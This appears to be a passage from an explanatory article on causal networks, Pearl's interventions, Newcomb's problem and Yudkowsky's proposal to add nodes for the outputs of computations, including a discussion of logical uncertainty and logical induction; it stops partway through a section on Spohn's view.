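# Causal Networks That Represent a Decision as the Output of a Computation

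## Causal networks, interventions and Newcomb's problem

A causal network is a diagram of which things depend directly on which others. The standard kind fails when two distant machines run the same calculation and nobody yet knows the answer. Both machines will show the same number, but the network cannot explain why the two unknown answers must agree, even if it includes every earlier physical fact about the machines.

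Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, runs into this failure when someone else can reproduce the agent's reasoning. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a manuscript from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) proposed adding nodes to the network for the outputs of computations and treating the agent's decision as one of those outputs. Both this repair and the puzzle that prompted it start from ordinary causal modelling.

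### Nodes, arrows and factorisation

Yudkowsky borrows a small example from *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Judea Pearl's book *Causality*. In the example, the season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement is more likely to be slippery.

Each of these five variables is a node. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. The parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached by following arrows out of it. So rain and sprinkler are the parents of wetness, and slipperiness is its only descendant.

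The arrows alone give no quantities. For those, the modeller attaches to each node a rule for its probability given its parents, and the probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product of one factor per node:

p(season, rain, sprinkler, wetness, slipperiness) = p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wetness | rain, sprinkler) × p(slipperiness | wetness)

The vertical bar means "given". Splitting one large probability into local pieces like this is called factorisation. Yudkowsky gives an example with these probabilities: 25% that it is summer, 80% that it is not raining given summer, 30% that the sprinkler is on given summer, 99% that the pavement is damp given that the sprinkler is on and it is not raining, and 80% that the pavement is slippery given that it is damp. The network gives this combination a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.0475,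 or a little under 5%.

Probability theory guarantees a similar but longer product for any set of variables, with each factor conditional on every earlier variable in the list. The network is a hypothesis because it omits some of these conditions. It implies that the sprinkler is independent of the rain given the season, and that wetness is independent of the season given the rain and sprinkler. Observation could show either claim to be false. The omissions also reduce how many probabilities must be specified. With four seasons and two values for every other variable, an unrestricted table needs 63 independent numbers, while the network needs 17.

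A variable screens off A from B if A gives no further information about B once the variable is known. Wetness screens off the season from slipperiness because, once we know the pavement is wet, knowing the season tells us nothing more about whether it is slippery. The season likewise screens off rain from the sprinkler, since it is the only reason the two are correlated in this network.

Learning about a shared effect, by contrast, can make independent causes dependent. Within a single season, rain and the sprinkler are independent, but they become dependent once we know that the pavement is wet, because ruling out one explanation makes the other more likely.

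### Error terms and the Markov condition

The same network can take the form of a short program, with one line for each node:

season ← f₁(u₁)
rain ← f₂(season, u₂)
sprinkler ← f₃(season, u₃)
wetness ← f₄(rain, sprinkler, u₄)
slipperiness ← f₅(wetness, u₅)

Each f is a deterministic function. All the uncertainty is in the error terms, the u's, which represent influences on a variable that do not appear in the network. Pearl's examples for wetness are a broken water pipe, which wets the pavement on a dry day, and a plastic sheet, which keeps it dry in the rain. The word "error" is slightly misleading, because an error term can represent any background condition the modeller does not know, not just something that has gone wrong.

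The leftward arrow is an assignment, as in a programming language, so reversing it changes its meaning, whereas the equation y = x + b means the same thing when rearranged as x = y − b. For example, "compute rain from wetness" describes a different mechanism from "compute wetness from rain".

The Markov condition is the requirement that the error terms be independent of one another:

p(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅) = p(u₁) × p(u₂) × p(u₃) × p(u₄) × p(u₅)

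The causal Markov condition is more often stated as the requirement that each variable be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Pearl proves that this holds in a network without cycles if the error terms are independent. Once a variable's parents are fixed, only its own error term can change it. Its non-descendants are computed from other error terms, which are independent of that one, so they give no further information about the variable.

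Pearl bases the expectation that error terms are independent on two assumptions. The first is that the modeller includes in the network every variable that causes two or more of the others. The second is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle, often shortened to "no correlation without causation", that if two variables depend on each other, then one causes the other or a third variable causes both. A modeller who forgets a shared cause breaks the first assumption, and can fix this by finding the cause and adding it to the network. The two machines with a common unknown answer are a harder case, because the modeller may not have left out anything physical.

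### One die roll in two envelopes

In Yudkowsky's example of an ordinary violation, someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper and seals each in an envelope. One envelope goes to Outer Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls another die, opens the envelope and announces the sum of the two numbers. The confederates' rolls happen so close together in time that light could not travel from one to the other.

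A careless modeller might treat the two places separately, drawing an arrow from the Mongolian die to the Mongolian sum and another from the Neptunian die to the Neptunian sum, and putting the unknown number in the envelope into the error term of each sum. Each half is correct on its own. For example, if the Mongolian die shows 5, the Mongolian sum is equally likely to be any number from 6 to 11.

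Together, the two halves of the network give wrong joint probabilities, because no path connects them and the network therefore treats the sums as independent. It gives a 1/12 chance of a 10 in Mongolia and a 1/12 chance of a 4 on Neptune, and hence a 1/144 chance of both. The real chance is zero, because a sum of 10 needs at least a 4 in the envelope, which makes the sum on Neptune at least 5. The network underestimates the chance of a pair of twelves, giving 1/1296 instead of 1/216.

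The problem is that the error terms of the two sums are completely dependent, because both are the number in the envelopes. A modeller can mark this by drawing a dashed arc between the two sums, the conventional sign for an unexplained dependence. But the simple product of factors is then no longer valid, so the network no longer yields probabilities.

The proper repair is to give the envelope's number a node of its own, with an arrow to each sum. The probability of any pair of sums then comes from adding up over the six possible contents e:

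p(Mongolian sum, Neptunian sum) = Σₑ p(e) × p(Mongolian sum | e) × p(Neptunian sum | e)

For sums of 10 and 4, every term is zero because no single e allows both. For two sums of 12, only e = 6 contributes, giving 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/216, the correct probability. The remaining error terms are the two local dice, which are independent. Once someone has read the number in an envelope, learning the result on Neptune doesn't help them guess the result in Mongolia, because the number screens off each sum from the other.

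One event can be inferred from another even when neither directly causes the other, as long as something explains the connection between them. If one sock of a matched pair is in a box at Proxima Centauri and the other turns out to be black, one can conclude at once that the distant sock is black. The distant sock hasn't changed, and nothing has traveled faster than light. Yudkowsky imagines two coins, tossed far apart, that give the same sequence of heads and tails for a thousand tosses. Nobody would accept "that's just an unexplained correlation" as an answer, and the Markov condition makes it a rule that such correlations must have an explanation.

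### Seeing a wet pavement and wetting it

A wet pavement is evidence of rain, unless someone wet it by emptying a bucket over it. Suppose it is summer, when Yudkowsky gives a 20% chance of rain and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on. Assume also that the pavement gets wet with probability 99% if it rains, the sprinkler is on, or both, and stays dry if neither happens.

The pavement is then wet with probability 0.99 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.4356. The probability that it rains and the pavement is wet is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. Someone who sees a wet pavement should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of rain from 20% to 0.198/0.4356, or about 45%, but should leave it at 20% if they have just poured water over the pavement themselves.

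Pearl's formalism captures the second case with an intervention, which he writes do(X = x). To intervene on a variable, delete the arrows into it and set it to the chosen value. In the product, this means striking out that variable's own factor and keeping all the others:

p(season, rain, sprinkler, slipperiness | do(wetness = wet)) = p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(slipperiness | wet)

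The factor p(wetness | rain, sprinkler) is gone because the bucket now determines whether the pavement is wet. Season, rain and sprinkler keep their earlier probabilities, and only the descendant of wetness changes in response. In the program form, the intervention replaces the line that computes wetness with "wetness ← wet". Ordinary conditioning instead keeps the whole product, discards the cases in which the pavement is dry, and rescales the rest to add up to one. Learning that the pavement is wet can therefore change the probability of rain, which is one of its causes.

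Intervention gives a causal network content that probabilities alone lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that a causal model predicts the effects of interventions as well as the correlations among its variables. Three hypotheses could fit an observed correlation between rain and wet pavements: rain wets pavements, wet pavements cause rain, or a hidden third factor causes both. If pouring water on the pavement does not make it rain, the second hypothesis is ruled out. If seeding the clouds then makes the pavement wet, the hidden factor is also ruled out, at least as the whole explanation.

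Pearl states explicitly that these predictions require the mechanisms to be autonomous, meaning that changing one leaves the rest as they were. If buckets of water made the neighbours turn off their sprinklers, the simple deletion would give wrong answers, and the network would need another arrow.

### Two formulas for choosing

An agent can use such a network to evaluate its own options, typically by comparing their expected utilities. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent assigns each outcome x a number u(x) for how much it values x, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. If vanilla ice cream has a utility of 5 and chocolate 10, a 50% chance of chocolate has an expected utility of 5, which beats 4.5 for a 90% chance of vanilla. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use when the outcome depends on what the agent does.

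Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act a, as if the agent had learned that it performs it:

EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) × p(x | a)

In *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey traces this account of preference to his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. Yudkowsky paraphrases the rule as saying that an agent should do what it would be glad to hear it had done.

Causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the act node, the node for the agent's physical act:

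EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) × p(x | do(a))

Philosophers developed CDT before Pearl introduced his notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes versions that Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper based on conditionals ("if I did this, that would happen"), and a version by David Lewis that averages over hypotheses about what causally depends on what. These versions recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold.

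EDT and CDT give the same advice about buckets and pavements, because nothing in that example influences both the pouring and the weather. They give different advice when the act and the outcome share a common cause. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%.

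Suppose that half the population carries the gene, including 90% of those who chew gum and 10% of those who do not. Conditioning on the act gives a chewer an 81% risk of death and an abstainer a 20% risk, so EDT appears to favor abstaining. Intervening on the act leaves the chance of carrying the gene at one half, which makes the risk 48.5% with gum and 55% without, so CDT favors chewing.

Most people side with CDT here. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells. An agent who notices a craving for gum already has evidence that she carries the gene. The craving screens off the act from the gene, so chewing is no further evidence of the gene, and EDT recommends it too. This reply works for agents who can observe their own inclinations. For other agents, Eells needed a more elaborate version, in which the agent treats each tentative decision as new evidence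 and reconsiders. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees this process will stop.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that split the field, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). The Predictor, a being with an outstanding record of predicting people's choices, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take both boxes or only box B.

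The Predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The Predictor has since gone away, and nothing can now change what is in the box. The agent knows all this.

| | Predictor foresaw "only B" | Predictor foresaw "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

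In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking only box B. Suppose a friend can see into box B from behind. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, she knows that the agent would be richer for taking both. This is the dominance argument, and CDT endorses it. The act and the contents of box B both depend on the agent's earlier state of mind, but an intervention on the act cuts the act's link to that state, so the probability that box B is full is the same whichever option the agent considers.

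Or one can look at how people fare. Those who take one box nearly always walk off with a million, and those who take both nearly always get a thousand. Conditional on taking only box B, a full box is close to certain, and so EDT's formula favours one box. (Eells dissented, and argued that his elaborated version of EDT takes both.)

Nozick found that almost everyone was sure of the answer, but that they split about evenly between taking one box and taking both, and each half thought the other was silly. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), readers who wrote to Martin Gardner after his 1973 *Scientific American* column on the problem favoured one box by 5 to 2, and Newcomb himself was a one-boxer. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

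Causal theorists say that one-boxers end up richer because the Predictor pays people to be irrational, much as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green, so the one-boxers' winnings do not settle the matter. Making the Predictor infallible does not settle it either. Some philosophers think that the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand, but Howard Sobel argues that an agent who took one box would still have done better by taking both.

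Nearly everyone agrees to follow dominance in cases such as the gum, where an act is only a symptom of something bad. Nozick, who was inclined to take both boxes, asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem is different. Gibbard and Harper thought that the two cases have the same structure.

Yudkowsky offers a preliminary reason to think that Newcomb's problem differs from the chewing-gum problem. If an agent can irrevocably commit to taking one box before the prediction, every decision theory, including CDT, recommends doing so, because the commitment will cause the Predictor to fill the box. CDT gives the agent no reason to swear off gum in advance, because no resolution alters a gene. The two problems therefore differ even according to CDT. But a causal theorist can accept this and still hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to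 take one box and irrational to act on it once the Predictor has left.

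## Testing a physical network and adding the output of a computation

The modeller could repair the network for the two envelopes because slips of paper carried the shared number to both places. Some correlations have no such carrier. The test for finding them uses a physical network, meaning one whose nodes all stand for physical states or events. The network must include every physical cause of the outcomes. If a sensible person who had inspected all these causes completely would still change their estimate of one outcome after learning the other, the network violates the Markov condition. Adding physical causes cannot repair it, because the network already includes them all.

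Yudkowsky's example of a network that fails uses two calculators, one in Outer Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. As with the dice, no signal can pass between them in time. Before then, an observer inspects both machines transistor by transistor and confirms that they are working multipliers holding the same two numbers, but she does not do the multiplication herself. Someone she trusts tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She has no reason to prefer one, so she gives each a probability of 50%.

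The physical causes of the displays are the states of the two calculators and, further back, the factory that made them both. Arrows run from the factory to each calculator, and from each calculator to its display. The factory explains why the machines are alike, but it affects the displays only through the machines, which the observer has already inspected. The Markov condition therefore makes the displays independent:

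p(both displays | calculators) = p(Mongolian display | calculators) × p(Neptunian display | calculators)

Each of the four possible pairs gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, including the two pairs in which the same multiplication has two different answers. A sensible bettor divides nearly all her probability between the matching pairs and leaves a little for the mismatched ones, which could happen only if a machine malfunctioned.

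| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Physical network | Sensible bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669168 | 669168 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669186 | 669168 | 0.25 | almost 0 |
| 669168 | 669186 | 0.25 | almost 0 |

### What the error costs

Bets on a single display do not reveal the mistake. The observer would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669186, and $1 for one that pays $10 if the Neptunian calculator shows 669168. Each ticket is worth $5 to her, which is also the value calculated from the physical network.

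The physical network gives the wrong values for bets on both displays. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. Yudkowsky would not pay 10 cents for it, but someone who trusted the physical network would value it at 0.25 × $100 = $25. Now suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168. Whichever answer is correct, one of the displays will match, so the buyer is certain to make ten cents. The physical network assigns the ticket only a 75% chance of winning, which makes it worth about $1.58, so someone who trusted the network would decline to buy it.

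The same user also fails to learn from seeing 669186 appear in Mongolia. The user should become almost certain that it appears on Neptune too, but the physical network leaves the probability at 50%.

### Adding the node

The two machines share a computation, which is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm whose output depends on X and the number it multiplies. Fixing X at 987 and the other number at 678 gives the computation 678 × 987, which has exactly one output. Yudkowsky assumes that a computation has the same output on every machine that carries it out. The assumption would be false of algorithms, since two calculators of the same design could multiply different numbers, such as 678 by 987 and 12 by 5.

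He therefore adds a node for the output of 678 × 987. This is a computation node, which the literature often calls a logical node. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short online summary of the theory, such nodes stand for the "unknown outputs of known computations". The network for the calculators then consists of six equations, written here as assignments:

factory ← f₁(u₁)
Mongolian calculator ← f₂(factory)
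Neptunian calculator ← f₃(factory)
product ← f₄(u₄)
Mongolian display ← f₅(product, Mongolian calculator)
Neptunian display ← f₆(product, Neptunian calculator)

Only two error terms remain. The first, u₁, represents whatever the observer does not know about the factory. The second, u₄, represents her uncertainty about the product, with equal probability on each of two candidates. It is unusual because it does not represent a physical influence. The two terms are independent, so the Markov condition holds again.

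To find the probability of any pair of displays, add up over the possible products o, just as one adds up over the possible numbers in the envelopes:

p(both displays | calculators) = Σₒ p(o) × p(Mongolian display | o, its calculator) × p(Neptunian display | o, its calculator)

If the machines are reliable, the probability that both displays show 669186 is 0.5 × 1 × 1 from the first candidate plus 0.5 × 0 × 0 from the second, or 0.5. A mismatched pair has probability 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0. These match the sensible bettor's probabilities. Knowing the product screens off each display from the other, and any doubt the observer still has, perhaps about a cosmic ray hitting one machine, is about that machine alone.

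The factory node cannot represent the shared information, because the observer could inspect the factory as thoroughly as she inspected the calculators and still not know the product. Once the factory's state was known, the displays would again be independent in a network with no node for the product.

Nobody can observe the product directly, so evidence about it always comes from a physical process that carries out the same computation, such as a calculator, long multiplication on paper or mental arithmetic. If the observer takes out a pocket calculator and it shows 669186, she can infer the product, and from the product she can infer what both distant displays show. Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about computations follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about causes. This claim leaves open whether a mathematical fact can be a cause, and he denies that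 it commits him to numbers floating in space and pushing on transistors.

### Why inspection settles the matter for dice

An observer who has read the number in the envelopes may still be unable to predict the roll in Mongolia, but complete knowledge of the local starting conditions uses up everything that distant events could have taught her. (Yudkowsky concedes that quantum physics complicates this, though he thinks the rule still generally holds.)

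With the calculators, the observer is in nearly the opposite position. She knows the starting state of every transistor in a working machine, and that state already determines what the machine will display. She just hasn't worked out what it will display, and she can learn this from a distant machine.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, because no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. Or we might know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it. We are then logically uncertain, which means unsure of what follows from things we already know, and thinking alone can remove this uncertainty.

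In the calculator example, the final digits of 678 and 987 are 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56, so the product must end in 6. Only one of the two candidates, 669186, does. The observer assigns it 50% because she has not yet noticed this, and she can easily correct that probability by reasoning alone.

A logically omniscient reasoner, one who knows every consequence of what she knows, would inspect the machines and give 669186 a probability of 1 on each display. The physical network would then correctly assign 1 × 1 = 1 to the matching pair and zero to the others. Treating the displays as independent causes no error when every probability is 0 or 1, because the displays have no uncertainty in common. The computation node is for reasoners with limited time or computing power. Yudkowsky describes their networks as spreading probability over "impossible possible worlds", a term he takes from the philosopher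 M. J. Cresswell. The observer, for example, assigns half of the probability to an impossible world in which 678 × 987 equals 669168.

### Whether a fixed number can have a probability

Some statisticians would reject the 50%. They would say that the product of 678 and 987 is a fixed value, so either it is 669186 or it is not. Those who define probability as long-run frequency are especially likely to object, because repeating the multiplication would always give the same result.

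Yudkowsky first answers that people are usually willing to assign probabilities to things that are already fixed. The number on a slip of paper in a sealed envelope is fixed, yet most people would assign a probability of 1/6 to its being a four. In another example, from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, someone draws a ball from a churning barrel of 30 red and 10 white balls. The collisions between the balls may determine which one comes out. The 75% probability of red describes our ignorance of those collisions, and a good enough computer model could predict the color with certainty.

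These examples show that we can assign a probability to something already fixed, but they do not quite cover arithmetic. In the envelope and barrel examples, the missing information is a fact about the physical world. A critic could accept probabilities for such facts and still reject them for sums that anyone could do.

The betting reply also applies to arithmetic. Yudkowsky offers a choice between two gambles. In the first, you are shot if the product is 669186. In the second, you are shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, a one in sixteen chance. A person who has not done the multiplication should take the first gamble. We could vary the odds of the second gamble until she is indifferent between the two, which would happen when her chance of surviving it is close to 50%. She would be using that number as a probability even if she refused to call it one.

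The first gamble is fatal because the product is 669186. Yudkowsky picked the number by tossing a coin. He holds that, whichever number comes up, the first gamble is the right choice for a reasoner with no other information, because the quality of a choice depends on what the chooser could tell at the time.

Yudkowsky limits this reply to decision theory. People can refuse to give the product a probability as long as they never have to act on it. If they do have to act, they need a quantity to multiply by utilities, and he knows of nothing better than a number between 0 and 1. He allows that a better decision rule might one day work with some other measure of belief.

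Yudkowsky also appeals to the Dutch book argument, which is less convincing here. According to this argument, if your degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky says that it applies to 678 × 987 as much as to anything else. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, following Eells, a bookmaker can also guarantee your loss by knowing a logical fact that you don't. Anyone who can multiply could sell the observer a one-dollar ticket on 669168 for 50 cents and be certain of keeping the money. By this standard, her even split is irrational, and only logical omniscience would protect her. The choice between gambles still shows that people act on degrees of confidence in arithmetic, but not what rules that confidence should follow.

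### Where the prior comes from

Yudkowsky does not say how to arrive at a prior (the starting probabilities) for a computation's output. He writes that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now, because the decision procedure is the same whatever those probabilities are.

Standard probability theory cannot supply probabilities for the unknown output of a computation. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the requirement until the reasoner has proved that A implies B, but this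 leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof.

One response is to require only that a reasoner's probabilities become consistent as its thinking time goes to infinity. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains why this requirement is too weak. A method could meet it while giving absurd answers about a computation until it had run the computation, when there was nothing left to predict. For instance, it could be 100% confident both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, and correct this only when the program finished.

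*Logical Induction* sets a stronger requirement, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every share, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover releases new proofs. Traders may buy and sell at the posted prices using any strategy that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

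This is a Dutch book test in which the bookmakers have limited computing power. A logical inductor can lose money to someone who happens to know the answer to a hard problem, but it cannot keep losing forever to someone who has found a pattern that is easy to compute.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists the possible traders, limits each one's losses with a budget, and combines them into a single trader. Each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no money. To guarantee that such prices exist, the traders' bets must vary continuously with the prices, with no jump from buying to selling at some threshold.

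Several of the paper's theorems concern computations that nobody has run yet. Suppose a program takes a very long time to finish but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and no general proof of this exists. The inductor will eventually learn the pattern. From then on, it will be nearly certain by the nth day that the nth run outputs one of these numbers, even if that run would take centuries. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

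The inductor also learns to give the three possible outputs probabilities that sum to about 1. If the prices kept summing to less, a trader could keep making a profit by buying one share of each and waiting for one of them to pay a dollar. Where the answers follow no pattern that the traders can exploit, the inductor assigns probabilities that match the answers' frequencies. For remote digits of π, it gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, as long as there is no quick way to predict the digits. Its prices also converge over time, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment of logical inductors, includes the theorem that the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution.

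There is now a principled account of what good probabilities for a computation node would look like, but no practical way to get them. The theorems describe what eventually happens over long sequences of statements, so they guarantee nothing about a single multiplication at a particular time. No one can calculate in general how long to wait, because a computable limit on the waiting time would make it possible to decide which statements have proofs, and no algorithm can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm also cannot focus on the particular question a decision-maker cares about.

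A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, but the modeller must still decide which computations get nodes and where the arrows go. Markov logic networks are built directly from logical formulas, but Garrabrant and colleagues consider them poorly suited to reasoning about computations. To reason about a machine, such a network would need a node for every intermediate state of the machine on every input, and working through it would be hardly easier than running the machine. Yudkowsky's network is small because one node represents the result of the entire calculation.

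The most serious gap for decision theory concerns counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" clause is impossible, such as "if 678 × 987 were 669168". Mathematicians reason comfortably about some of these. In 1993 they would have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. The theorem was proved in 1994, and by strict logic anything follows from its being false, including 1 = 2. An agent that runs a deterministic procedure faces the same difficulty when it asks what would happen if the procedure had a different output. A logical inductor may well assign sensible probabilities in such cases before it finds the relevant proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees this.

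### Sea levels and bread prices

Calculators are not the only challenge to "no correlation without causation". The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001) that any two quantities that both rise steadily will be correlated, even if they have nothing to do with each other. His data cover eight years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
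| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Sea level and the price of bread are each above average in half of the years. If they were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half of them, years 5 to 8. The figures are the same for the two calculators, where the physical network assigns a probability of a quarter to a pair of outcomes whose correct probability is a half. Sober stipulates that sea level and bread prices rise for separate reasons, so a common cause cannot explain the correlation.

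Philosophers disagree about how much this counterexample damages the principle of the common cause, as San Pedro (2010) recounts in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*. Kevin Hoover holds that the data show only an association in the sample, and that a real correlation would need a single probability model covering both series. Daniel Steel builds a model in which mixing data from different periods produces a genuine correlation, and he accepts the counterexample. San Pedro agrees that the correlation is genuine, but thinks it is a by-product of how the data are modelled and may not need a causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, criticises attempts to defuse the counterexample and attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and proposes a different version of the principle.

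Whoever is right, Sober's correlation disappears after a complete physical inspection, while the calculators' correlation persists. If someone had fully inspected whatever raises the sea at Venice and whatever raises the price of bread in Britain, learning this year's bread price would tell them nothing more about this year's sea level. Even knowing only the year is enough to remove the correlation, which arises from pooling different years. San Pedro calculates that both quantities are above average with probability 1 in the later half of the period. The calculators' correlation, by contrast, concerns a single pair of events at a known time.

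Another difference is that a logically omniscient statistician would find the same correlation in Sober's table, because it is in the numbers, but for that statistician the calculators' displays would not be correlated.

A node added to restore independence may not represent a real cause. Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó proved in 1999 that one can always add such a node mathematically, because any probability model can be enlarged to include events that screen off any finite set of its correlations. San Pedro points out that these events may have no physical meaning, and he admits that he cannot see how the year could be a cause of anything in Sober's example.

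The computation node therefore needs more justification than that it screens off one display from the other. The further justification is that the observer can calculate the product with a pencil or pocket calculator, without looking at either display, and then predict both. She can likewise look up the year in a calendar, so the year is a useful node for Sober's data even if years cause nothing.

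## Placing the agent's own decision in the network

An agent facing Newcomb's problem may be in the same position as one of the two calculators, if the Predictor runs the agent's reasoning somewhere else. The agent is then part of the system it is modeling. Before it can compare its options, it has to decide which node of the network represents its choice.

Decision theorists have proposed several networks that place the agent's decision differently. All of them include the agent's act, the prediction and the payoff. They differ in what causes the act, and therefore in how much of the network changes when the agent considers a different option.

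### The act and the earlier state of mind

Yudkowsky gives the standard causal network a timetable. At 7 a.m. the Predictor examines the agent's state of mind, at 7:30 it fills box B or leaves it empty, and at 8 the agent acts. The arrows are:

state of mind at 7 → prediction → box B → payoff
state of mind at 7 → act → payoff

Suppose half of all past players took one box, half took both, and the Predictor was right every time. The state of mind explains this record without any arrow between the act and box B, just as the number in the envelopes explained the two sums.

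The agent treats the act node as its choice. This node represents a physical event, such as a finger pressing a button, and can affect only the payoff. An agent that knows the past record but nothing about its own earlier state assigns a 50% probability to the box being full, whichever act it chooses.

To draw this network, the modeller must know what the Predictor examined and that the act comes too late to affect the box. The modeller does not need to know how the state of mind leads to the act.

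### Pearl's added variable

An intervention on the act node is something the modeller does to the network from outside. No node stands for the decision to intervene. Yudkowsky describes an alternative, which he credits to Pearl's work of 1988, that brings the decision inside. Each variable X that someone could manipulate gets an extra parent, F. The possible values of F are "idle" and one instruction do(x) for each value x that X could take. The probability rule for X becomes:

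p(x | parents, F) = p(x | parents) if F is idle
p(x | parents, F) = 1 if F is do(x)
p(x | parents, F) = 0 if F is do(x′) for some other value x′

X follows its usual causes while F is idle, and any other value of F overrides them. In the summer pavement example, observing a wet surface while F is idle raises the chance of rain from 20% to about 45%, while F = do(wet) leaves it at 20%. Both figures come from ordinary conditioning, so the modeller no longer needs a special rule for deleting arrows.

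For Newcomb's problem, the network is the earlier one with an extra arrow into the act:

F → act → payoff
state of mind at 7 → act
state of mind at 7 → prediction → box B → payoff

Given the same past record, someone who sees a player take one box while F is idle can be sure that box B is full. If F is instead set to do(one box), the probability that box B is full is 50%. The same network therefore gives both the evidential theorist's probability and the causal theorist's, and an agent who treats F as its choice gets the causal theorist's.

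Yudkowsky warns against taking F's lack of parents to mean that decisions have no causes. The season has no parents in the pavement network either, yet the Earth's orbit and tilt cause the seasons. A modeller who draws a node without parents assumes only the Markov condition, which here requires whatever determines the node to be independent of the error terms of the other variables.

Human decisions often break this condition. Someone testing whether wet pavements bring rain might wait until the rain stops before pouring the water, and would then find a correlation that the pouring did not cause. Clinical researchers toss coins to assign patients to treatments to avoid this kind of problem. Even a fair coin does not prevent it if the researchers reuse a list of tosses that already assigned the same patients in an earlier drug trial, because the same people would then get both treatments.

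So a modeller who adds F must know that the causes of the decision have no other connection to the outcome. If F is the agent's own decision, this condition fails in Newcomb's problem, because the Predictor has studied those causes. F better describes an unforeseen outsider who moves the agent's hand. A causal theorist may reply that imagining such an outsider is the right way to isolate an act's effects. Yudkowsky concludes instead that the decision needs parents. We already model other people's decisions this way when we expect a passer-by to be more likely to pick up a $50 bill than a $1 bill.

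### Spohn's decision situation

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued from 1976 for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but later came to think that causal decision theory itself recommends taking one. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he reaches this conclusion by separating the decision from the act. Most decision theorists represent both with one node.

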